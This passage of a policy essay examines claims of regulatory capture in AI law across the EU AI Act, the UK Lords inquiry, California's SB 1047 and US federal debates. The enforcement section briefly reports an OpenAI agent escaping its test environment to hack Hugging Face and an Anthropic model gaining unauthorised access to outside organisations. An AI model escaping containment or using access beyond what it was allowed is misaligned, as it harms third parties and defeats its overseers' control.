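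In May 2023, the same month he asked the Senate to introduce licences, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon took this back. The two positions are compatible in principle, because the licences were meant for future systems, while the high-risk label would have applied immediately to GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. But Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, pointed out that the white paper described OpenAI's safety measures at length, yet the company resisted when lawmakers proposed to make such measures a legal minimum. That is a reason to doubt how much regulation OpenAI wanted. It also counts against the claim that OpenAI was lobbying for a heavy law to hold back its smaller competitors, since in Brussels it lobbied for a lighter one.

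### The European challengers

By late 2023 the strongest resistance came from European start-ups and the governments behind them. Mistral, a French company that published the weights of its first models, and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, feared that excessive regulation of foundation models would put them at a massive disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised Mistral.

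On 9 November 2023, at a technical meeting of the member governments, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Later that month the three governments circulated a joint paper in favour of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). There would be no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). On 28 November a group of AI experts sent the German government a letter of protest.

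The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* noted that the proposed codes would have covered large and small providers alike. An earlier idea would have bound only the biggest providers, most of them American. The three governments rejected it, despite the advantage it offered European firms, because they thought customers might trust an exempt company less. Ng and Andreessen feared that equal duties would crush small firms, but these governments, speaking for small firms, supported equal duties as long as they were weak.

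The word "capture" played little part in this campaign. Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments spoke of protecting European challengers, while critics such as Chander accused companies of hiding a financial interest behind talk of public benefit. Taylor Wessing attributed the three governments' U-turn to pressure from national AI companies. If that is right, this case of firms changing a government's position on AI rules is better documented than any that critics had produced about licensing. It would also fit Stigler's point about the political strength of small firms, since the companies were start-ups. It is unclear how much O personally contributed, because a former minister's presence on one side shows access but does not establish influence.

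The largest American developers would also have benefited from a law without binding duties for their models, so the interests of challengers and incumbents overlapped more than the challengers suggested. In February 2024, about two months after the final deal on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its strongest model without publishing the weights.

### What the Act requires

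Negotiators reached that deal on 8 December 2023 and rejected the three governments' main request. The Act imposes binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, with fewer duties for open models and more for models that pose "systemic risk". A model that crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities or reach.

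| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Model under a free and open-source licence | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
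| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure it against theft | No | No | Yes |

Open developers therefore got modest relief. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, which is much of what the waived paperwork would have contained. They must still provide a copyright policy and a summary of training data, which may burden a small team more than the waived paperwork.

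An open developer above the threshold gets no relief, even though it loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. Meta was the only large American company in this position, and the Commission's guidelines made things worse for it because they do not count a licence as open if it restricts users above a certain size. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The exemption therefore helps small open developers and leaves the biggest one with the full set of duties. LeCun, as Meta's chief AI scientist, could fairly have complained about that, but he could hardly have called it a victory for large firms over small ones.

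### Who signed the code of practice

The Act states the duties in general terms, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code explaining how a company could meet them. Jackson (2025) reported in *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook* that the code's publication had slipped from 2 May to 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Jackson's examples of these models were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama.

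Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act also binds companies that refuse. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that observers expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

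Some 26 companies were among the first to do so, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The main developers responded as follows:

| Company | Response to the code |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM | Signed |
| Mistral, Aleph Alpha | Signed |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused |
| Chinese developers | None on the first list |

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He concluded that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk but not those on transparency and copyright. It accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed.

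The list of signatories only partly fits the capture argument. The big closed developers signed and the leading American publisher of open weights refused, which supports the argument. But Mistral also signed, as did Black Forest Labs and Pleias, two small European companies that publish weights, and the most prominent objector was one of the richest companies in the world. A signature is also poor evidence of enthusiasm, because the law applies either way and signing makes compliance easier. OpenAI's signature in 2025 doesn't show that it wanted the duties in 2022.

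### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover, so a company with €20 million risks up to 75 percent of its turnover, while one with €5 billion risks at most 3 percent. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and is unlikely to fine a small developer anywhere near 75 percent. But the rule on fines is the one part of the general-purpose regime that is plainly harsher on small firms, and it has attracted much less attention than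 the compute threshold.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), drawing on Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which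 could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that it applies to them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act's strictest duties do not cover the stage at which these models did damage, which leaves OpenAI and Anthropic with weaker obligations than the Act seems to promise. A research exemption also protects universities, so its existence is not evidence that companies shaped the text in their favour.

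By late 2026 the complaint in Brussels was mostly that officials were doing too little. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, and in November civil society groups urged EU leaders to back enforcement in full. Uuk writes the newsletter for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 pause letter and favours strict rules. But the Commission's first moves count against the idea that OpenAI and Anthropic control the law, because those companies are its first targets and nobody has reported a comparable inquiry into a small open developer.

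### The House of Lords inquiry

On 2 February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI*, one of the first official documents to treat regulatory capture as a danger in AI policy. The committee had heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence. On the same day, ambassadors from the EU member states endorsed the final text of the AI Act. Britain had no AI bill at the time. The government preferred to let existing regulators apply general principles, and in 2023 it had set up a body to test advanced models, which became the AI Safety Institute.

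The committee described two routes to capture. Companies might lobby, or officials who lack technical knowledge might come to rely on a narrow pool of private experts and, without anybody intending harm, write rules that keep new competitors out. The second route is closer to policy researchers' concerns about information and expertise. It hardly appears in the American argument, which usually depends on a chief executive deliberately seeking capture.

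The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the committee that large AI businesses must not be allowed to build a "government-protected cartel" based on "speculative claims of AI risk". The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, feared that incumbents would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Neil Lawrence, who holds a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind, saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes open models, said that weak competition policy had already produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers".

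Microsoft and Google gave the evidence that best fits the accusation. Both said they were very supportive of open technologies in general, but believed that powerful, openly available language models created security risks serious enough to need more guardrails. So two incumbents in Britain did ask for restrictions that would have fallen on open competitors, though they may have been right about the risks. The committee concluded that releasing models without guardrails might pose credible dangers, and the minister, Viscount Camrose, said he would be very much in favour of open models if they could be frozen at their current abilities.

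The committee found that the risk of capture was "real and growing". It based this finding on testimony, much of it from witnesses with money at stake on one side or the other, and its discussion cites no British rule that a company had already shaped in its favour. It looked closely at one case, that of Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the AI Safety Institute and had previously put money into companies in the field he was overseeing. The committee found no suggestion of a link between those investments, Hogarth's appointment and the government's later turn towards safety. It criticised the government for telling the public too little about how it was managing the conflict of interest and for setting no public deadline for resolving it.

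The recommendations follow from this diagnosis:

- Make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, without backing open models against closed ones or stifling low-risk open developers.
- Measure how new policies and standards affect competition, and have outsiders challenge them before they are final.
- Train officials so that they depend less on companies, and publish proposed technical standards for consultation.
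- Confirm within six months of a senior appointment that the person's conflicts of interest have been dealt with.

The committee thought warnings of human extinction were exaggerated and the government was too focused on them, but it still called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. It considered relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms naïve. It judged that catastrophes killing more than 1,000 people in Britain were unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. Andreessen's version of the argument doesn't allow for this combination of views. The committee took the danger of capture seriously and drew the lesson Carpenter and Moss recommend, that governments should protect the rule-making process from capture and then make rules.

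Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, conceded little in the government's reply of 17 April. She promised to minimise harm to open-source work, pointed to new powers for the competition regulator, and described the existing policy on declaring conflicts of interest (Donelan, 2024). Baroness Stowell, the committee's Conservative chair, was disappointed. In a public letter of 2 May, Stowell (2024) wrote that safeguards against capture needed "to go beyond declaring interests", and that even an unfounded perception of closeness between officials and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust.

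In a second letter on 16 May, Donelan (2024) answered that competition was already a core objective of digital regulation and that the government would consider, before legislating, whether new measures would unduly dampen it. She responded to the worry about outside experts by saying that the government had brought expertise in-house "without compromising our impartiality", through an AI Safety Institute staffed with people from leading AI companies. The institute was not a regulator and would not decide regulation, which limits the risk of capture. But hiring from the companies is one way officials can come to share the companies' assumptions, and the committee had asked for outside challenge because ministers are badly placed to judge their own impartiality.

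## California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024, while the European Union was finishing its AI Act. The bill was detailed enough that the capture argument could be tested against its individual clauses. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk; Economic Security California Action; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. No large AI developer sponsored it.

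### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied its duties only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of computation costing more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027 a state agency could change the FLOP figure but not the dollar figure, which only rose with inflation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the FLOP threshold.

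Many companies fine-tune an existing model (train it further on new data) instead of training one from scratch. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become its legal developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. If 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, 3 × 10²⁵ costs about $30 million, so few start-ups would have reached that threshold.

Before training, the bill required the developer to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a redacted safety plan. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight, or something comparably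 grave. It prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computation, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, plus damages.

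Wiener changed nearly all of this as the bill moved through the legislature. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed the March version, and the Assembly committee analysed the June version. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund listed the last major changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, or similar performance | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Same as June |
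| Fine-tuned models | Original developer must set requirements for those who adapt its model | Whoever uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes the developer | Same, but only above $10 million |
| Safety duty | Rule out dangerous capabilities before training, under penalty of perjury, or adopt safeguards | Plan giving "reasonable assurance"; auditor's certificate before release from 2028 | Plan showing "reasonable care"; yearly audit from 2026 |
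| Shutdown | Required if the developer cannot rule out the dangers | Covered models, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Penalties | 10%, then 30%, of development cost; courts could order deletion | Same as March | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost; no mention of deletion |
| State agency | New Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | No division; nine-member board approves another agency's rules |

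The March version would have been by far the worst for small developers, because its "similar performance" test would have covered any cheap model that matched an older, expensive one through better training methods. The cost threshold had replaced that test by early June, before the start-up campaign against the bill became prominent.

The Assembly committee insisted that the bill created no licensing regime. That is true of the final text, under which nobody needed permission to train or release a model. It is a generous description of the June draft, which the committee itself had toughened. Under that draft, developers could not release a model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor, a requirement much like a licence. By early August the bill no longer required the certificate, only that developers hire an outside auditor.

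The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, which under the June draft would have collected fees, accredited auditors and redrawn the compute threshold. The division was the part of the bill most exposed to capture in Stigler's sense. The remaining board had one seat for the open-source community and one for the AI industry, and nobody with a financial interest in a regulated company could sit on it. But the bill also lost provisions from earlier versions that required developers of covered models to sell access at published, uniform prices and banned anticompetitive discrimination between customers, which helped incumbents. Calvin attributes this deletion to feedback from start-ups as well as larger companies.

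### Answering for other people's copies

The most serious objection was that developers would be held responsible for what others did with open weights, which would make open release too risky. Ng and LeCun opposed the bill, and Ng's horsepower argument applied directly to it because it selected models by the computation used to train them. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm". In a letter of 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill favoured closed models over open ones.

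Suppose Meta published a covered model that refused to help with biological weapons, and someone downloaded it, cheaply retrained it to stop refusing, and used it in an attack. Meta could not have detected or prevented this, but under SB 1047 the attorney general could still sue it for failing to take reasonable care. The bill extended the duty of care to derivatives of the model and required the safety plan to cover the removal of safeguards. A closed developer can meet such a duty by monitoring its customers, but an open developer has to be confident that its model is acceptably safe even without its safeguards.

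Several clauses made this harder for open developers. One voided any contract that shifted liability to users in exchange for access to the model, so a licence telling downloaders that they bore the risk might not have protected Meta. Another told courts to consider whether a developer's safety plan was inferior to those of companies with comparably powerful models. Most of those companies would probably have kept their models closed, so courts would have judged open developers partly against the practices of closed ones.

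The best evidence for the objection came from the Assembly committee, which supported the bill. It noted that the original developer remained responsible for a model until somebody else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the original computation, and doubted that anyone could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). OpenAI advised that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of GPT-4's reported training data. The committee's remedy was to let regulators lower the threshold from 2027.

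Wiener's side had good answers too. Calvin explained that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm, and not if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It required reasonable care, a standard courts apply throughout negligence law, instead of the earlier "reasonable assurance", which sounded more like a promise about the result.

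The objection therefore holds in a narrower form than the campaign against the bill suggested. SB 1047 would not have threatened any open model that then existed, since none reached the threshold. It could have stopped a company from publishing a much larger model that was dangerous once stripped of its safeguards, while a company that kept the same model's weights private could have continued selling access. That is a real competitive disadvantage, but it exists because nobody can recall published weights. Legislators may accept it if they think such a model could help kill thousands of people, but they have good reason not to if they think the danger is remote, so they disagree much more about the danger than about capture.

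The bill also had an apparent drafting error. The August amendments added the $10 million threshold to the definition of a derivative. Read literally, the new definition excluded a copy that somebody had fine-tuned for $1,000, although cheap fine-tuning was the main worry. An open developer could hardly have relied on this exclusion, because the safety plan still had to address every kind of later modification.

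### The "Little Tech" campaign

Trade groups for the largest technology companies had opposed the bill since February, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Investors became prominent later. On 21 June, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator published a letter, signed by more than 140 founders, warning that the bill "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent" (*'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento*, 2024). The signatories also said it would undermine competition (Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz published its own open letter, and Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is".

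"Little Tech" was an odd name for a campaign with such wealthy backers. In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) reported more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers. The firm was right that founders have interests of their own, and that a company with many in-house lawyers handles paperwork more easily than one relying on outside counsel, but its claims about the bill were less reliable.

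The most alarming claim came from Y Combinator, which wrote that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that an honest mistake about a model's risks would not be perjury, which requires knowingly making a false statement. Andreessen Horowitz largely conceded the legal point but argued that executives would be swearing to guesses about the size of hypothetical disasters, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk. That criticism was fair, and the August amendments dropped the perjury clause.

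The firm also claimed that the $100 million threshold was nearly meaningless because AI start-ups routinely exceeded it, but it cited how much several had raised, not how much they had spent on the computation for one model. It predicted that advances in hardware would soon bring many start-ups over the FLOP threshold, but cheaper computation also makes a fixed dollar threshold harder to reach. It said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, though the bill placed those duties on developers, a term that excluded people who made small modifications. The firm did find a real gap in the summer version, whose fine-tuning threshold had no dollar figure, so falling prices could eventually have made small firms liable. Wiener added the $10 million minimum two weeks after the letter.

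Critics called the bill's shutdown requirement a kill switch. Wiener said it had never applied to copies outside the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the June wording applied this limit to derivatives but not to models themselves. However, the same draft classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, which supports Wiener's reading. The final wording settled the dispute by applying the limit to both. Wiener's answer did not address the wider objection, though, because a developer could still have been liable for copies outside its control, even if it did not have to shut them down.

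Wiener also overstated some things. He said the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred, but an imminent threat to public safety would have been enough for penalties. He also said the law covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. The state's privacy law works that way, but SB 1047 contained no such clause. Andreessen Horowitz drew two incompatible conclusions from this omission in the same paragraph: that the bill reached developers with no connection to California, and that developers could escape it by moving away.

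Wiener mainly argued that a legal duty to do safety testing was modest because the large companies had already promised the White House they would do it. An opponent could reply that even a law that costs OpenAI and Google little may raise their rivals' costs. But the bill would have applied only to rivals that spent over $100 million training a single model, so the capture argument fits a well-funded challenger much better than the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter.

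### Who took which side

Most of the companies that would benefit from safety rules, according to the capture argument, opposed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta all wrote to California lawmakers with their concerns (TechRepublic, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*). Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that the company was worried above all about open source and that the bill was "really hard" to fix (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). OpenAI's letter came after the August amendments and argued for federal action instead. Wiener complained that the letter did not criticise any specific provision, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of his reply. OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill when the Assembly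 voted (Ghaffary, 2024).

Anthropic took longer to decide. On 23 July its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, asked for changes, including that the bill hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of being enforced before any harm occurred. Wiener said the August amendments took these concerns into account. Anthropic then concluded that the benefits likely outweighed the costs, though it still found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

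Musk supported the bill, although it could have covered his own company, xAI. LAist reported that former OpenAI employees turned whistleblowers also supported it. Hinton said the bill took "a very sensible approach" to balancing AI's promise and its risks, and Bengio wrote an article in its favour. Their support is evidence of sincere concern, but it does little to answer the objection about open weights.

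Other supporters included the state council of the service workers' union and several small AI companies. Opponents in June included the National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, and the California Land Title Association. Clément Delangue, who runs the open-model platform Hugging Face, also criticised the bill. Opposition from small businesses and open developers fits the capture argument, but the incumbents that were supposed to want the rule also opposed it.

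Defenders of the argument could reply that Anthropic was the company that captured the process. It obtained amendments and then became more supportive of the bill, and it already had a voluntary safety policy much like the one the bill would have required. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI similarly complained that the amendments seemed designed "to appease a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers. But Anthropic asked for lighter enforcement, which would have helped Meta too, whereas a firm trying to burden its rivals would want stricter enforcement. Amodei wrote in a 2026 post that Anthropic had been "ambivalent" on SB 1047 and had objected that its size threshold was too low. He was defending his own company's record, but his account is consistent with the July letter.

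A second reply is that OpenAI opposed a state law because it hoped to shape a federal one. That would fit with Altman's 2023 request for a federal licensing agency. OpenAI's opposition would also make sense if the company found it convenient to ask for a law Congress was unlikely to pass. Either way, a preference for federal rules is not evidence that OpenAI lobbied for strict ones.

The third reply seems the best. A law can entrench large companies even if they fight it, because they may misjudge their interests or prefer no law to one that hurts others more than them. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, argued in June that the bill gave special treatment to the largest existing models and their derivatives, and so would hold back new entrants. The argument had some merit, because the bill then exempted derivatives from most duties. A developer could even have copied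 its own model and claimed the exemption. The committee closed that loophole the same month.

But this third reply drops the claims that incumbents wanted the rule and lobbied for it, and keeps only the claim that it would have done harm. Critics who cared chiefly about that harm might have softened as Wiener raised the thresholds, but the trade associations did not. In late August the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill, and on 12 September the NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's national association, asked for a veto. Continued opposition from open developers was more reasonable, since the liability they feared was weaker but still there.

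### Congress and the veto

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, acknowledging that members of Congress rarely intervene in state bills (Lofgren, 2024). She warned that companies might leave California or withhold models there. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that some of her claims were inaccurate and that he had not known of her concerns until the letter arrived. On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed.

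Another letter, from House Science Committee Democrats to the speaker of the Assembly, came closest to the capture argument. The Democrats wrote that openness gives small firms access to markets and that SB 1047 put this at risk, citing the Mozilla statement that Ng and LeCun had signed in 2023. They also objected that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. The bill's supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published guidance in July and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it. The final text required developers to "consider" such guidance.

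Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, then opposed the bill. She cited the House members and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued in Fortune that the bill was well intended but would harm American innovation. Li also ran World Labs, a start-up that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI's letter cited Pelosi and the House members. *Lies and deception*, an account hostile to the campaign against the bill, traces these citations and argues that they began with false claims about the bill's text. At the least, the citations made the opposition look more independent than it was, because several opponents were relying on one another.

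The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9 the next day, according to the reference article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave different reasons from those of the investors. He faulted the bill for "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings or for critical decisions, and that it imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large model performed them. He expressed concern for innovation, but the message does not mention incumbents, start-ups' compliance costs or open-weight models. He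 rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

The veto was an awkward victory for "Little Tech". The size threshold protected small developers, but Newsom cited it as a flaw in the bill. A legislature that accepted his reasoning could have extended the safety duties to smaller models, the outcome the investors said they feared. Ng could more easily welcome the reasoning, since he too had argued that small models can do harm and that governments should regulate uses. thezvi, a newsletter that backed the bill, replied that restrictions on use come too late for a dangerous system because nobody can enforce them on its users.

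Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor was saying the bill went both too far and not far enough, and that his office had not raised this criticism while the bill could still be amended. In the same release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed "the deep pocketed tech industry". This is an accusation of regulatory capture in the wider sense, in which companies block a rule the public needs. The lobbying record supports her accusation better than the claim that incumbents wanted the bill, but nothing in the record shows that lobbying decided the veto, and Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month.

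Newsom asked a group of experts led by several academics, including Li, to analyse the risks of leading models. Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, so her selection gave the bill's supporters some reason for suspicion. The group's recommendations nevertheless became the basis of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which required large developers to publish their safety plans but dropped the liability for harm that had made SB 1047 so contentious.

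## The Trump administration and the attempts to block state AI laws

In the summer of 2024, while California's legislators were amending SB 1047, Republican U.S. senators began using the capture argument against federal AI rules. By the end of 2025, President Trump's case for stopping states from regulating AI included a version of it. OpenAI and Google had also requested that policy.

### Vance at the Commerce Committee

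At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and privacy on 11 July 2024, JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio and formerly a venture capitalist, granted that AI posed some real dangers, for example that better chatbots might help predators reach children. But he worried that this legitimate concern was leading to rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have" (Tech Policy Press transcript). He said that the chief executives of large technology companies often come to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation, and that a law passed under that pressure would serve them and not the American consumer. Axios (2024) reported the remarks that day and described Vance as a leading contender to be Trump's running mate, and Trump chose him four days later.

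Vance raised this point with Morgan Reed, who represented an association of app developers. Reed agreed that any company with large compliance resources behaves this way. He later told Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri that if a federal agency licensed large language models, the licences would go to companies worth trillions of dollars. Schmitt alleged an "unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and big technology companies "to crowd out future competition".

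None of them named a company, a clause or a meeting. Schmitt argued that the largest firms supported sweeping rules because only they could comply, but he inferred this motive from the benefit to them. Another witness, Amba Kak, offered evidence against this view. She said some big technology companies were arguing in their policy papers that regulators should ignore the training of models and look only at the results. Ryan Calo, a law professor, suggested a tiered system, because Google, Meta and Amazon can follow much more detailed rules than a small business can. A tiered law would have addressed much of Vance's concern without abandoning regulation.

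Vance also spoke favorably of state legislation. He said states sometimes do something smart and sometimes something stupid, and Congress could learn from both before imposing a national regime. Reed preferred a single national privacy law to "31 flavors" of state law. Seventeen months later, the administration in which Vance served took a position on AI much closer to Reed's.

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the accusation more bluntly while Democrats still controlled the Senate. The committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* summarises an opening statement in which he claimed that "Big Tech and the Radical Left" were working to have federal agencies regulate AI in ways that would harm entrepreneurs. He preferred narrow laws against specific harms, such as his bill against sexual deepfakes.

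### The Paris speech

On 11 February 2025 Vance, by then vice president, addressed foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said the people who demand regulation most aggressively are "very often" those who already have an advantage in the market (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, he said, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He promised that American law would keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field".

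Vance's remarks on incumbents were milder than what the critics said in 2023. Ng had accused large companies of creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, and Andreessen had accused chief executives of seeking a cartel. Vance recommended asking a question, a sensible one for any interested party. He mentioned neither extinction nor open models there, but he did add a complaint that Ng never made, that "massive players" might use AI to censor people or control their thoughts.

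In the rest of the speech, Vance treated the question as less open. He began by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and later said that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Answering his question seriously would require examining each proposed rule, and some might turn out to help the public. His claim about who demands regulation was also out of date. In the largest American fight over a safety bill so far, three advocacy groups had sponsored it and OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it.

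His best example was the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which he said leaves smaller firms with endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines. That argument is about harm to small firms, and its soundness doesn't depend on whether any large company wanted the law.

### Did the investors supply the argument?

Several links between the investors and the officials are public. Andreessen backed Narya Capital, the venture firm that Vance co-founded before entering politics. Sriram Krishnan, Trump's senior policy adviser on AI, came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz. David Sacks, whom Trump appointed to oversee AI and cryptocurrency policy, was also a venture capitalist. Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned the previous summer under the name "Little Tech", the phrase Vance used in Paris.

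These links show that investors had access to the officials and shared an outlook with them, but not that anybody gave Vance the argument. He had criticised large technology companies for years. Republicans also did not need investors to teach them to distrust AI agencies, since Josh Hawley had warned of regulatory capture at the Senate hearing of May 2023, three weeks before Andreessen published his essay. In a documented exchange with an interested party at the July 2024 hearing, Vance put the idea to Reed, a trade association's witness, who agreed with it, but Vance had already stated his view before Reed replied.

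### OpenAI asks for relief

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs sent the White House proposals for the administration's planned AI strategy (Lehane, 2025). The first paragraph approvingly cited Vance's Paris speech, in which he had told officials a month earlier to be suspicious of incumbents. OpenAI, itself an incumbent, asked officials to protect it from state laws.

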